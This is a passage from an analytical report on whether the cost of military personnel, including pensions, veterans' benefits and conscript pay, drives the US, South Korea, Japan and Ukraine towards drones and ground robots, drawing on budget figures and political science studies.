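On these figures, a member costs the government roughly $268,000 a year. The service pays about half of that, and only about a sixth of its share is deferred compensation. The claim that pensions and veterans' benefits push generals towards robots therefore depends mostly on costs outside the service's budget. If personnel costs do influence a service, current pay and allowances probably matter more than deferred compensation.

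Other budgets pay around 50 per cent of a service member's cost, which could also bias the service against machines. In the earlier example of a $10 million crew and a $6 million machine, the service kept the crew once another department paid about 19 per cent of the crew's cost. But other budgets also pay part of the cost of a machine's operators and mechanics, so the bias depends on how many fewer people the machine needs.

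### Estimates for a whole career

In 2019 the Reserve Forces Policy Board published estimates of the lifetime cost of an Air Force lieutenant colonel ($6.8 million) and master sergeant ($4.0 million). Both estimates assume retirement after twenty years of active service and death at 78. They come from the Individual Cost Assessment Model, which the Air Force Reserve developed. The model starts from past spending and uses random variation to allow for differences in how long people live and when they serve full-time or in the reserve.

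The Pentagon's own costing tool gives similar results. When the Board extended the tool's annual costs over a lifetime, assuming 2.1 per cent annual inflation, the totals were $7.1 million and $4.1 million.

The sergeant's $4.0 million matches the 2005 newspaper figure but doesn't confirm it, because prices had risen in the meantime and the Board's sergeant stays long enough to draw a pension. A recruit who leaves after four years would cost much less in pay and pension, though not necessarily in veterans' benefits.

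The Board preferred higher estimates of $9.7 million and $6.9 million, which include $2.87 million at each rank for weapons purchases, construction and research. Those shared costs don't belong in a comparison with machines, so the lower figures are more useful here.

### Costs that automation can't save

Replacing soldiers with machines cannot reduce the old pension debt that the Treasury is paying off in instalments. The Treasury paid $154.4 billion towards it in 2025. The White House expected the payment to be $161.4 billion in 2026 and $23.5 billion in 2027, a drop that doesn't depend on replacing any soldiers.

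Including this debt in the cost of a current member makes automation look more valuable than it is. The Reserve Forces Policy Board included it when it calculated the yearly cost of an active member to the whole government in 2018. Its figure, which excluded weapons, operations, construction and research, was about $181,300, of which $49,000 was the Treasury's pension payment.

By contrast, the Board's figure for veterans' benefits is too low. The Board used $9,526 per member, apparently by dividing VA's budget by the number of living veterans. That gives the average cost of a veteran in one year, but employing someone for another year can lead to decades of benefits. CBO's later estimate is more than nine times as high.

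Replacing service members with machines can avoid future costs, but not those already owed. If the services replaced 10,000 average active members and needed no new operators, they would save about $1.3 billion a year, including roughly $230 million in charges for pensions, savings accounts and retirees' healthcare. VA would eventually avoid costs worth about $900 million for each year that those people would have served. The retirement fund would still pay about $85 billion in pensions in 2027, because the retirees receiving them have already served.

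Someone who leaves after fifteen years normally gets no traditional pension, so the government can avoid paying one it has been funding all that time. However, the service gets no refund of the charges it has already paid, and it may owe separation pay. It saves only the charges for the remaining years, so the financial benefit again goes mostly to another part of the government.

### Rules for counting the full cost

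The Pentagon has rules for calculating what its people cost. Instruction 7041.04, issued in 2013 and reprinted by the Reserve Forces Policy Board, tells officials to consider deferred as well as current pay when they choose between military staff, civilian staff and contractors. It includes an example of an analyst's job in Washington that a lieutenant colonel, a civilian or a contractor could do.

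| Who does the job | Amount used in budgeting | Full cost to the Pentagon | Full cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant colonel | $193,920 | $209,009 | $236,814 |
| Civilian employee | $155,367 | $164,570 | $178,971 |
| Contractor at a government office | $195,667 | $195,667 | $195,667 |
| Contractor at its own office | $240,390 | $240,390 | $240,390 |

The officer costs about $1,700 less than the contractor at a government office on the budgeting figure, but about $13,300 more on the full cost to the Pentagon. The job and the people are the same in both comparisons, so the choice between officer and contractor depends on which costs the official counts. The civilian is the cheapest on every measure, so an official could save money without a machine by hiring a civilian.

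Even the figure for the full cost to the government looks low, because the Treasury, VA and other departments together add only $27,800 for the officer. If VA's share were closer to CBO's $90,000, the officer would also cost more than the contractor at its own office. The figures come from different years, but the gap is much too large for inflation to explain.

The Board complained mainly that the rules didn't cover reservists, but its complaint about the missing lifetime cost matters more here, because an annual figure is hard to compare with a machine's life-cycle cost. Dennis McCarthy, a former assistant secretary of defense, told the Board that officials reviewing the reserves could not agree on how to calculate personnel costs.

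A more basic limit is that the instruction compares one kind of worker with another, and its example includes no machine. An official could follow it exactly without asking whether automation would be cheaper, though some may have asked anyway.

### The forecast for 2039

In July 2012 the think tank CSBA reported that the cost per active-duty member had risen by 46 per cent in a decade. It warned, in a forecast the Reserve Forces Policy Board later quoted, that personnel would consume the entire defence budget by 2039 if the cost kept growing at that rate and the budget only kept up with inflation. Neither condition held for long.

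Growth in the cost of each member slowed sharply. By the Board's count, the military personnel accounts cost $84,800 per active member in 2013 and $90,400 in 2018, a rise of less than 7 per cent, which was slightly below inflation. Costs then rose faster, to about $133,000 in the 2027 request, but the increase since 2013 is about 57 per cent before inflation. At the forecast rate, it would have been 70 per cent after inflation.

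The budget also grew. In 2013 the Board put the cost of "taking care of people" at more than $250 billion, just over half of the Pentagon's budget, which implies a budget of around $500 billion. The American Action Forum, a think tank, puts national defence funding at $1.06 trillion for 2026, including $155 billion from a special spending law. National defence funding is a slightly broader measure than the Pentagon's budget, but the difference is far too small to explain the doubling. The President requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, of which $350 billion depends on another special law.

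The forecast that personnel would reach 100 per cent of the budget by 2039 must have started from a share of about 36 per cent in 2012, assuming the size of the force stayed the same. On that path the share would have reached about 61 per cent by 2026. Military pay, the accrual charges and the health programme actually came to about 28 per cent of the Pentagon's regular 2026 budget.

Other estimates of the share can be much higher because they count different things. The Board wrote in 2019 that taking care of people still consumed well over half of the budget. Yet in its breakdown for 2018, compensation was only 31 per cent of the Pentagon's cost per active member, and most of the rest went on operations, weapons and research.

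Still, compensation per service member in the 2026 budget was 4.1 times its 1970 level after inflation, according to a CBO estimate cited by CRS. But much of the recent growth has been in veterans' benefits, which do not come out of the budgets the services use to buy weapons. If Congress made the services pay CBO's $90,000 for each active member, their yearly personnel bill would rise by about $117 billion, or 57 per cent of the 2027 request. The services would then have a much stronger reason to replace people, unless Congress also gave them the money to cover the increase.

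## What American planners said and what they funded

The cost of personnel was an explicit reason in two prominent American arguments for military robots, both from January 2014, when defence budgets were falling. The Pentagon's funding decisions fit this reasoning poorly, because it cut research on uncrewed systems when budgets were tight and asked for an enormous increase in 2026, when it also wanted to spend more on its people.

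### A smaller force with more machines

Work and Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, predicted that uncrewed and autonomous systems would dominate warfare, and left the year blank to avoid arguments about the date. Robert Work then headed the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Shawn Brimley was its director of studies. They expected the United States to adopt these systems out of "operational necessity" and because personnel costs and the cost of developing crewed weapons were rising unsustainably.

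American planners thought people had become so expensive that the armed forces would have to employ fewer of them. The forces would also have fewer crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, which were getting more expensive because they needed stealth, long range or strong defences to survive guided missiles. Meanwhile, guided weapons were spreading to more countries and armed groups, and a small force might lack the numbers to beat them, however good it was. Uncrewed systems could make up the numbers. This argument rests on the need to replace numbers lost to rising costs, not on a direct comparison between the cost of a robot and a soldier.

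Work and Brimley reported that compensation per active-duty member grew by 57 per cent after inflation between 2001 and 2012, while personnel's share of the Pentagon's base budget, which excludes war spending, rose from 30 to 34 per cent. They warned that the share could reach 46 per cent by 2021 even if compensation growth slowed to its historical rate of 2.6 per cent a year. Reaching that level would also require budget cuts, because nine years of 2.6 per cent growth with a constant budget and force size would raise the share to only about 43 per cent. As with CSBA's forecast for 2039, budgets rose instead, and the share was about 28 per cent in 2026.

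The planners wanted the smaller force to be at least as effective as the larger one it replaced, and warned against favouring weapons that were merely "good enough" for current enemies. They accepted that individual machines would be easier to destroy. Cheap drones could be "built to be lost", as long as enough of the group survived. In 2014 this was a prediction, and no test results supported it.

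Work and Brimley's argument is weaker for counterinsurgency, which traditionally requires many troops relative to the local population. They thought a smaller US military would rarely have enough, and suggested mixed units of people and machines. Their example was a demonstration in which ground and air robots dispersed a simulated crowd. This is little evidence that robots could replace soldiers who have to tell insurgents from civilians, and they expected people to remain better at ambiguous decisions for some time.

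Press coverage put more weight on the money. *Think Tank*, a Defense News article (Weisgerber, 2014), opened with rising personnel costs and falling budgets and mentioned operational necessity only later. Work became deputy secretary of defense that year, which gave him a chance to act on the paper. According to CNAS, the paper became the intellectual foundation of his "third offset strategy", a plan to use new technology to keep a military advantage over rival powers. CNAS published the paper, so it has an interest in saying this. The strategy's name refers to Cold War efforts to offset larger Soviet forces with better weapons, so its declared aim was to stay ahead of rivals, whatever its effect on personnel costs.

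### General Cone's smaller brigade

General Robert Cone ran the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which plans how the Army will organise and fight. In January 2014 he suggested that a brigade might shrink from about 4,000 soldiers to 3,000, with robots and drones taking over some of the work. The Washington Times (2014) quotes him asking whether the Army could automate some of a brigade's functions "given the fact that people are our major cost", although Popular Science described cost as an unstated motive. Cone also cited the Navy's success in running ships with fewer sailors.

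The 2030 date in Popular Science's headline seems to come from another general, Keith Walker, rather than from Cone. The magazine credited Cone with saying that the change would need a scientific breakthrough, which it said he expected between 2030 and 2040. The Washington Times attributes that remark to Walker, who was talking about the balance between fighting and support troops and did not mention robots. Cone said only that he had guidance to think about the idea.

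Besides cost, Cone cited a loss of firepower. Nextgov's *The Future of the Army* (2014) reports him saying that the Army had lost some of it by putting more resources into protecting its troops. A brigade with fewer people to protect could presumably spend more on weapons.

*Smarter robots likely in Army's future, planners say* (Vergun, 2014), from the Army's own news service, gives a slightly different account. In it, Cone wants to automate functions so that brigades keep their capability with fewer people. The Army was already planning to shrink from about 540,000 soldiers to 420,000 by 2019. If it was going to lose the soldiers anyway, even a machine that performed poorly compared with a crew would look very good compared with an empty post. Personnel costs could therefore leave an army relying on worse machines without anyone having decided that worse performance was acceptable. Cone's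 comment that 3,000 soldiers was "probably enough to get by" hints at this, although he was imagining a brigade with better technology.

There was little money for the robots, however. *Shrinking Army Studies Buying Robots to Replace Soldiers* (2014) reports that the Pentagon was cutting research and development on uncrewed systems by $1.3 billion that year, more than a third. Its request for all uncrewed systems was $4.1 billion, of which $3.7 billion was for aircraft and only $13 million, or 0.3 per cent, for ground systems. Dyke Weatherington, the official in charge of uncrewed warfare, said that two years earlier his colleagues hadn't understood how steep the decline would be. Tight budgets made soldiers look expensive, but they also made robots harder to afford. Colonel Kevin Felix, who took part in an Army seminar on future technology that month, noted that robots would also cost money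 to buy and maintain.

The Army made slow progress with ground robots. It published a robotics strategy in 2017, and *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots* (Kimmons, 2017) says the Army hoped that robots would carry equipment for soldiers on foot patrol by 2025. Such robots would make soldiers' work easier without replacing them. AFCEA's *Army of Robots* quotes Army secretary Christine Wormuth saying that the Army had begun fielding its first robots outside bomb disposal "this year". Wormuth took office in 2021, so this was at least seven years after Cone's speech.

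### What the drone money would displace

The Pentagon's plans for fiscal 2027 are far larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The widely reported figure of about $55 billion is the request for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and is evidently mostly the same money as the $53.6 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) puts that office's request at up to $54.6 billion, compared with $225.9 million in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

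The group replaces Replicator, an earlier effort to field large numbers of cheap drones quickly. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works on integrating it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

Much of the money would not buy anything that could replace a soldier. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the $53.6 billion:

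| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Getting autonomous machines to work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Less than a third of the money goes on buying uncrewed systems, and some of the rest pays for people. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which will need staff. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the command.

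The President asked for a total defence budget 42 per cent larger than the year before, so the drones would mostly be an addition. The same request includes a large pay raise and $21.5 billion for barracks. The barracks money exceeds the $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems under drone dominance, and $10.2 billion of it is for new buildings. Barracks last for decades, and a department that expected machines to soon replace the troops who live in them would have little reason to build more.

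This plan relied on money that Congress might not provide. The Pentagon put $350 billion of its request, including much of the drone money, into a separate bill that it hoped would pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of that sum to "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". In June 2026 two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, indicated that they doubted the Senate would pass such a bill.

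A few days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained what he would do without the money. He said the department would consider how many "exquisite" (advanced and very expensive) "weapons and systems" to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Michael described this as a choice between expensive and cheap weapons and did not propose having fewer soldiers. The trade could still reduce personnel costs indirectly if the department gave up crewed aircraft or ships.

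Congress may prefer different tradeoffs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the discretionary request for priorities that include drones, munitions and shipbuilding. The bill's total is almost the same as the President's request, so the committee apparently took the money from elsewhere in the bill. It also objected to funding these priorities through "one-time infusions of cash alone".

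In October 2026, Hegseth was still seeking one-time money, asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to produce many more autonomous weapons. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion but adds that it's unclear from the budget request whether the two overlap. Adding them could therefore count the same money twice.

The one-time purchase also makes more sense as an attempt to build up stocks and factories quickly than as a way to reduce a yearly payroll, since drones need replacements and crews every year.

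### Aviation posts and a drone battalion

The Army's decisions about its own units are a more direct test because they involve particular jobs. In 2025 the Army moved to cut aviation posts while shifting towards drones. This looks like the exchange of people for machines that Cone had in mind, but cutting posts saves money only if the Army ends up with fewer people overall. If it retrains a helicopter mechanic to repair drones, it keeps paying the same salary and will owe the same pension. Helicopters are also expensive to buy and fly, so the Army could have wanted fewer of them even if their crews had cost nothing.

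In November 2025 the Army also set up a battalion of 600 soldiers in the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe to specialise in drone warfare. Less than a year later General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, ordered it to return to being airborne infantry, according to ABC News' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026). The Army said the battalion would finish its experiments after two exercises in Germany and pass on what it had learned. One official said the Army had always planned to reconsider the unit's future at that point, although most people had expected its drone work to continue.

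Accounts of the decision focus on priorities and personalities. CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion* (2026) reports tension between LaNeve and the senior officers who had championed the unit, including his predecessor, Randy George. TechRadar's *US Army is phasing out its futuristic drone and robot assault battalion* describes the decision as part of a "back-to-basics" approach.

The decision is weak evidence for or against the idea that personnel costs push the Army towards drones. The battalion needed 600 soldiers to study and operate its machines, and the Army will still be paying them when they return to the infantry. These accounts also contain no reports that the drones performed badly. The episode does show that a change of leader can reverse a move towards drones while the cost of soldiers stays the same.

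### Other reasons for wanting drones

Officials explaining the recent spending have talked much more about war than about payroll. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's use of drones "at cost and scale" and to protect its own force. In Axios' *U.S. Navy leaders agree* (2025), the head of the Navy's special forces urges the military to "embrace the robots" as machines fight each other and people stay at a safer distance. By August 2026, Iranian drones had killed US troops, brought down an Army helicopter and forced the military to use up scarce interceptor missiles. These attacks help explain why more than a quarter of the drone dominance money is for defence against drones.

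The timing also counts against personnel costs as the main cause of the increase. In 2014 compensation had been growing quickly and the budget was falling, so the pressure to replace people should have been strong, yet the Pentagon cut research on uncrewed systems. In 2026 it requested about 240 times as much money for its autonomy group while the whole budget was growing fast. That multiple exaggerates the change because the group was new and had started small. The technology had also improved a great deal since 2014. Personnel costs may have encouraged a long-term interest in drones, but they rose too gradually to explain a sudden jump. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are an obvious explanation for it.

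Sparing lives is harder to separate from saving money, since preventing an injury also saves years of spending on medical care and disability payments. One way to distinguish the two motives is to see whether planners start by automating the most dangerous jobs, which would suggest they mainly want to protect people, or the jobs that employ the most people or the most expensive ones, which would suggest they mainly want to cut the payroll. The $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack fits the aim of protecting people better. So does a Navy engineer's comment, quoted by NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, that uncrewed systems can work in high-risk areas "without putting people in harm's way". Supply convoys fit both motives because they are dangerous and also need many drivers.

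Planners want large numbers of drones partly to save money, but mostly on other weapons. Michael wanted cheap drones in place of expensive equipment, and Hegseth wanted millions of them. The clearest recent statement that also mentions people came from Mark Esper, then defence secretary, in October 2020. The Arms Control Association quotes him saying that uncrewed warships would strengthen the fleet affordably "in terms of both sailors and dollars". By listing sailors separately from dollars, Esper treated them as scarce in their own right. That could reflect trouble finding recruits, but it could equally mean that the Navy wanted its existing sailors for other ships. Recruiting gaps can't explain Cone's proposal, because the Army was deliberately reducing its number of soldiers in 2014.

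None of these officials said they would accept a machine that did the job worse. They promised equal or greater capability, or talked about having more weapons. Their statements therefore don't support the most important part of the argument, that planners were willing to trade performance for personnel savings.

The planners' public statements are limited evidence of their motives. A general whose army is shrinking has good reason to present the cuts as modernisation, and a programme's supporters can win approval by promising savings that never arrive. An official who wanted to save on pensions might not say so, because telling soldiers that they cost too much could hurt recruiting. Cone's remark deserves some weight because he volunteered it, but he was only suggesting an idea and had no programme to approve.

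In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that decision-makers' beliefs, beyond the official reasons, shaped which uncrewed weapons the United States bought. Some decision-makers believed that new technology would revolutionise war, and some that the country had to keep its own casualties low. Each service also had its own idea of its proper job. If Schneider and Macdonald are right, a service may cite personnel savings to support a machine it already wants and ignore similar savings from one that threatens its identity. LaNeve's decision to return a drone unit to airborne infantry fits that pattern, though a single case can't establish it.

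Claims of savings are easier to check than motives. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that uncrewed systems don't automatically cost less if the services staff and operate them like crewed ones. A service that buys drones to save on personnel should therefore be able to name the posts it will cut, and its personnel budget should then stop including them.

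## Comparing countries where soldiers are cheap, expensive or scarce

The American record alone can't separate the effect of the cost of soldiers from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Comparing countries that pay their soldiers very differently provides a rough test. If lifetime personnel cost drives automation, countries that pay soldiers more should automate more. If countries with cheap conscripts automate just as fast, a shortage of people or the danger of the work is the more likely cause.

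South Korea, Japan and Ukraine are useful to compare because all three are investing in uncrewed systems. South Korea relies heavily on conscripts, Japan has only volunteers, and Ukraine is drafting men to fight a war.

### What a conscript really costs

A conscript's pay is a poor measure of his cost, because the law makes him serve whatever the pay. The real cost includes the wage he would have earned elsewhere. Economists such as Walter Oi and Milton Friedman used this argument against the American draft in the 1960s. President Nixon's Gates Commission adopted it in 1970, and the draft ended three years later. The commission considered the gap between a draftee's pay and the pay that would have persuaded him to volunteer a tax that no budget recorded.

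The commission also saw that armies use too many conscripts when conscripts look cheap. By the same reasoning, they will buy too few machines.

South Korea has paid its conscripts far less than the minimum wage, though their pay has risen quickly. Sergeants, the highest conscript rank, earned 608,500 won a month in 2021, which was 45 per cent of the 2017 minimum wage (Moon, *Soldier Salaries Increased by 12.5%... Sergeant Monthly Pay 608,500 Won*). Their pay was due to reach 1 million won in 2023 (Yang, *Next Year's Sergeant Monthly Pay 1 Million Won*). By 2026 conscripts earned between 750,000 won and 1.5 million won (about $1,100) a month, depending on rank (Financial News, 2026). The government also adds up to 550,000 won a month to their savings.

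A South Korean army conscript normally spends two months at the lowest pay rate, six at each of the next two and four at the highest. His pay averages about 1.12 million won a month, or 1.67 million with the full savings payment. A full-time job at the 2026 minimum wage pays about 2.16 million, roughly 490,000 more than the higher figure. That gap comes to roughly 590 billion won a year for every 100,000 conscripts. Free food and housing make the true gap smaller, but many conscripts could earn more than the minimum wage in civilian jobs, which makes it larger.

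So part of the rise in conscript pay has only moved a hidden cost into the budget, because the country was already giving up the civilian work these men would have done. A rise like this could still push the armed forces towards machines, because they now see more of the cost.

### South Korea's empty posts

South Korea's active force fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military. In 2023, the Korea Institute for Defense Analysis expected the force to stay above that level until 2033. Yi (2026), in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*, reports that the institute expects fewer than 400,000 troops in 2038 if the system stays as it is.

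The government gives this shortage as its main reason for automating. In its 2027 budget proposal, it described a move from "manpower-heavy forces" to technology, citing the security environment and the shrinking pool of conscripts, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026). The defence ministry plans to cut the number of guards on the border with North Korea from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and use AI surveillance instead. Ahn Gyu-back, the defence minister, called it "physically impossible" to keep lining the fence with troops.

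In December 2026 South Korea's National Assembly approved a defence budget of 72.66 trillion won for 2027. *하사 1호봉 월 보수 300만원 수준으로... 내년 국방예산 사상 첫 70조원 돌파* (함, 2026) lists 721.3 billion won for AI and for units that combine crewed and uncrewed systems, which is 45 per cent more than in 2026 but still only 1 per cent of the total. Another 774.6 billion won goes to drones and defences against them.

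The ministry's other plans would raise its personnel costs, so saving money is unlikely to be its main aim. It wants career soldiers to make up 63 per cent of the force by 2040, compared with 40 per cent now, and it is raising their pay. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) gives a target of about 40 million won a year for staff sergeants. A conscript who receives the full savings payment costs about 20 million won, so replacing one with a staff sergeant doubles the cost before any pension. The ministry is choosing career soldiers because it expects to run out of cheaper conscripts and needs specialists to operate its new equipment.

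The shortage is also partly a political choice. South Korea conscripts only men, and President Lee Jae Myung wants to let them choose between 10 months as ordinary conscripts and 36 months as better-paid non-commissioned officers. The current army term is 18 months, so with the same yearly intake, a 10-month term would leave 44 per cent fewer conscripts in uniform at any time. The ministry has been reluctant to shorten service. It also plans to fill gaps without machines, by hiring contractors to guard rear bases and passing coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard.

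It isn't clear whether the automated border will be worse than the guarded one, because sensors and soldiers have each missed the same man. In November 2020 he climbed the fence from the North, and a loose screw kept the sensors from raising an alarm. On New Year's Day 2022 he crossed back in the same division's sector. This time the alarm worked and cameras recorded him, but the soldiers on duty missed him.

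That division, the 22nd, will be one of the first two to get a specialised border unit, in October 2027. According to Hwang (2026), *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, the Army will assess these units before creating larger ones. The change will also free combat troops for training, so much of the benefit will come from making better use of soldiers the Army still pays. However, Asia Economy reported in April 2026 that the ministry was well short of the processors it needed for its AI plans and had no data centre to house more.

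Danger to soldiers is a separate motive. After a mine injured three soldiers in September 2026, the Army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, proposed sending robots and drones into the Demilitarized Zone instead of people. He admitted that the technology had gaps and that a robot might stray across the border and cause an incident. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Kim and the US commander in Korea agreed that thorough testing had to come first, so the Army wasn't, at least in public, offering to accept a less safe machine.

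### Japan's volunteers and coastal drones

Japan has a similar population problem but no conscription. Its Self-Defense Forces recruited only about half the people they wanted in fiscal 2023, and by March 2025 they had about 220,000 members for some 247,000 posts. Japan's Ministry of Defense called the need for uncrewed systems urgent "as Japan's population declines" in *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (March 2026).

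Japan's main new programme is SHIELD, a coastal defence system of aerial, surface and underwater drones that the ministry aims to establish in fiscal 2027. *Japan Eyes Mass Drone Use for Coastal Defense* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that SHIELD will use thousands of drones of more than ten types, but that many problems remain. *Japan's reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a Chinese state media article critical of the build-up, cites reports that Japan is considering a larger plan for about 52,000 uncrewed systems over five years.

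Spending on uncrewed systems has not closely followed the recruiting problem. The ministry's budget document, *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2026), shows contracts for these systems falling from ¥179 billion in fiscal 2023 to ¥115 billion in 2024 and ¥111 billion in 2025, when the shortage was already severe. Contracts then jumped to ¥277 billion in 2026, including ¥100 billion for SHIELD. The ministry attributes the timing to foreign wars and to technology that now lets it acquire many drones quickly. Large contracts also make yearly totals uneven, so the earlier fall may mean little.

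Japan gives cost as one reason for buying drones, but the ministry compares them with conventional equipment, not with soldiers. It says drones are cheaper and quicker to buy, can work in dangerous places, reduce human losses and need less training. Only the claim about training suggests a saving on personnel. Some of the drones are also expensive. Japan's 2027 request includes 17 MQ-9B SeaGuardian surveillance drones for ¥292.2 billion, or about $112 million each, according to Shephard's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline*, although the price may include ground stations and support.

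Japan is short of military personnel and is spending more to attract them, which raises their lifetime cost. Its 2026 budget sets aside ¥581 billion for better pay, living conditions and careers in the forces, more than twice the amount for uncrewed systems. The package includes deferred compensation in the form of higher payments to members who have to retire young.

Comparing pay and automation across countries makes it hard to separate the effects of cost and scarcity. A volunteer force that can't find recruits has to offer more, so scarcity shows up partly as higher pay, while a conscript force can leave pay alone and end up with empty posts. Two countries with the same shortage could therefore have very different personnel costs, and automation in the volunteer force could be attributed to cost when the cause was scarcity.

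### Ukraine's ground robots

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine's armed forces numbered 880,000. Many front-line units were still short of infantry, even though the government had already lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25. In February 2025 it offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a bonus of 1 million hryvnias, about $24,000, for a year's service.

Ground robots now carry supplies, collect the wounded and lay mines, and some carry guns. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with only ground robots and aerial drones. Officials planned to field up to 15,000 ground robots in 2025. They usually say that robots keep soldiers out of areas where enemy drones would probably kill them. The Statesman's *New Arsenal*, an editorial on the war, also attributes the change to "mounting manpower pressures" and describes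 saving people as a strategic aim in itself.

These robots can be clearly worse than soldiers at the job. They get stuck, lose their radio links and need operators. A person can usually cope better with a blocked track. But a robot that often fails can still be the better choice if the alternative is a soldier who may die on the way, or nobody at all.

Ukrainian soldiers are expensive for their government. Front-line pay can reach about 120,000 hryvnias a month, several times the average wage, and the family of a soldier killed in action receives 15 million hryvnias, or roughly $360,000. That is more than ten years of pay at that rate and would buy many supply robots. Ukraine therefore has financial, moral and military reasons to use robots, and we can't tell from its behaviour alone how much the money matters. It probably matters little to a brigade commander who has too few infantry and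 doesn't make the payments.

### Voters who prefer equipment

In *The Myth of Military Myopia* (2009) and the book *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that democracies knowingly choose equipment over soldiers even when soldiers would fight better. He reasons that richer people pay more tax, so a middle-income voter pays less than an equal share for equipment, while the burden of service and casualties is harder to pass to the rich.

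Suppose five voters earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $150,000, and all pay the same rate of tax. The middle voter pays 13 per cent of the bill for any equipment. If the burden of military service falls equally, that voter bears 20 per cent of it. The middle voter will prefer equipment unless it costs more than one and a half times as much as soldiers for the same result. If equipment and soldiers have the same total cost, the voter will accept equipment that is only two-thirds as effective as soldiers. With more inequality, the voter will accept even less effective equipment.

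Caverley's main case is Vietnam. He argues that President Johnson's administration relied on firepower instead of putting more troops among the population because voters would bear less of the burden, even though this reduced the chance of winning. If he is right, democracies can knowingly choose a less effective way to fight. But the voters in his account want to avoid service and casualties, not the cost of pensions.

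James McAllister disputed this account of Vietnam in *Who Lost Vietnam?* (2010), placing much more of the responsibility for the strategy on General William Westmoreland and the Army. If the generals chose firepower because they preferred it, the case is weak evidence about voters. In *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Jason Lyall matched democracies with similar autocracies and found that the type of government had no effect on whether a state defeated an insurgency. Democracies may still prefer equipment, but this result casts doubt on the idea that the preference makes them lose more often.

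The tax argument is also weaker for a volunteer army. Taxes pay for volunteers' salaries and pensions just as they pay for tanks, so the middle voter gets the same discount on both. That voter's only remaining reasons to prefer equipment are casualties and the fear of a future draft. Countries can also adopt cheap drones without pressure from democratic voters, since Russia uses them on a huge scale.

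### Mechanised armies and insurgents

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson provide broader evidence that replacing people with equipment can make an army worse at some jobs. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), they asked why states usually defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so much less often in the twentieth. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, measuring mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle. More mechanised armies were more likely to lose, even after allowing for other influences. Foreign support for the insurgents and fighting as an occupying power also made defeat more likely.

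Their explanation is that vehicles separate soldiers from local people. Older armies moved on foot and took much of their food from the countryside, so they had to deal with the population. A mechanised army gets its supplies from its own bases, so it learns less about who the insurgents are. It then punishes the wrong people and creates more enemies.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was heavily mechanised, while the 101st Airborne had far fewer vehicles and spent more time on foot among the population. Lyall and Wilson found that the 101st gathered better information and used force more selectively. However, the two divisions had different commanders and worked in different areas, and Wilson had served as a planner for the 101st.

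The cause of the wider pattern remains disputed. Smith and Toronto replied in *It's All the Rage* (2010) that mechanisation does not explain the outcomes. Armies mechanised in the same century in which nationalism spread, empires collapsed and foreign powers armed more rebels, and statistical controls may not fully separate these changes. Caverley's theory suggests that states with a lot of equipment may enter wars they care less about, because fighting puts little burden on their voters. They might then lose because they give up sooner, not because their vehicles keep them from learning about the population.

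Even if Lyall and Wilson are right, their study doesn't show that personnel costs led to worse armies. Many states bought tanks and trucks to fight other states, and the vehicles turned out to be a handicap against insurgents. The study is still a useful warning to buyers of autonomous systems about what they measure. Soldiers on patrol also talk to people and learn who lives where, and a test that counts only detected intruders would miss what is lost when a machine replaces them.

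### Pay, threat and demography together

A simple ranking of countries seems to support the idea that expensive soldiers lead to automation, but only under some definitions of spending on uncrewed systems. An American service member costs the services about $133,000 a year. Japan's personnel budget comes to roughly $70,000 per member, and a South Korean conscript receives at most about $15,000 in pay and savings support. Under those definitions, the share of the defence budget that each country gives to uncrewed systems follows the same order.

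| Country and budget | Spending included | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|
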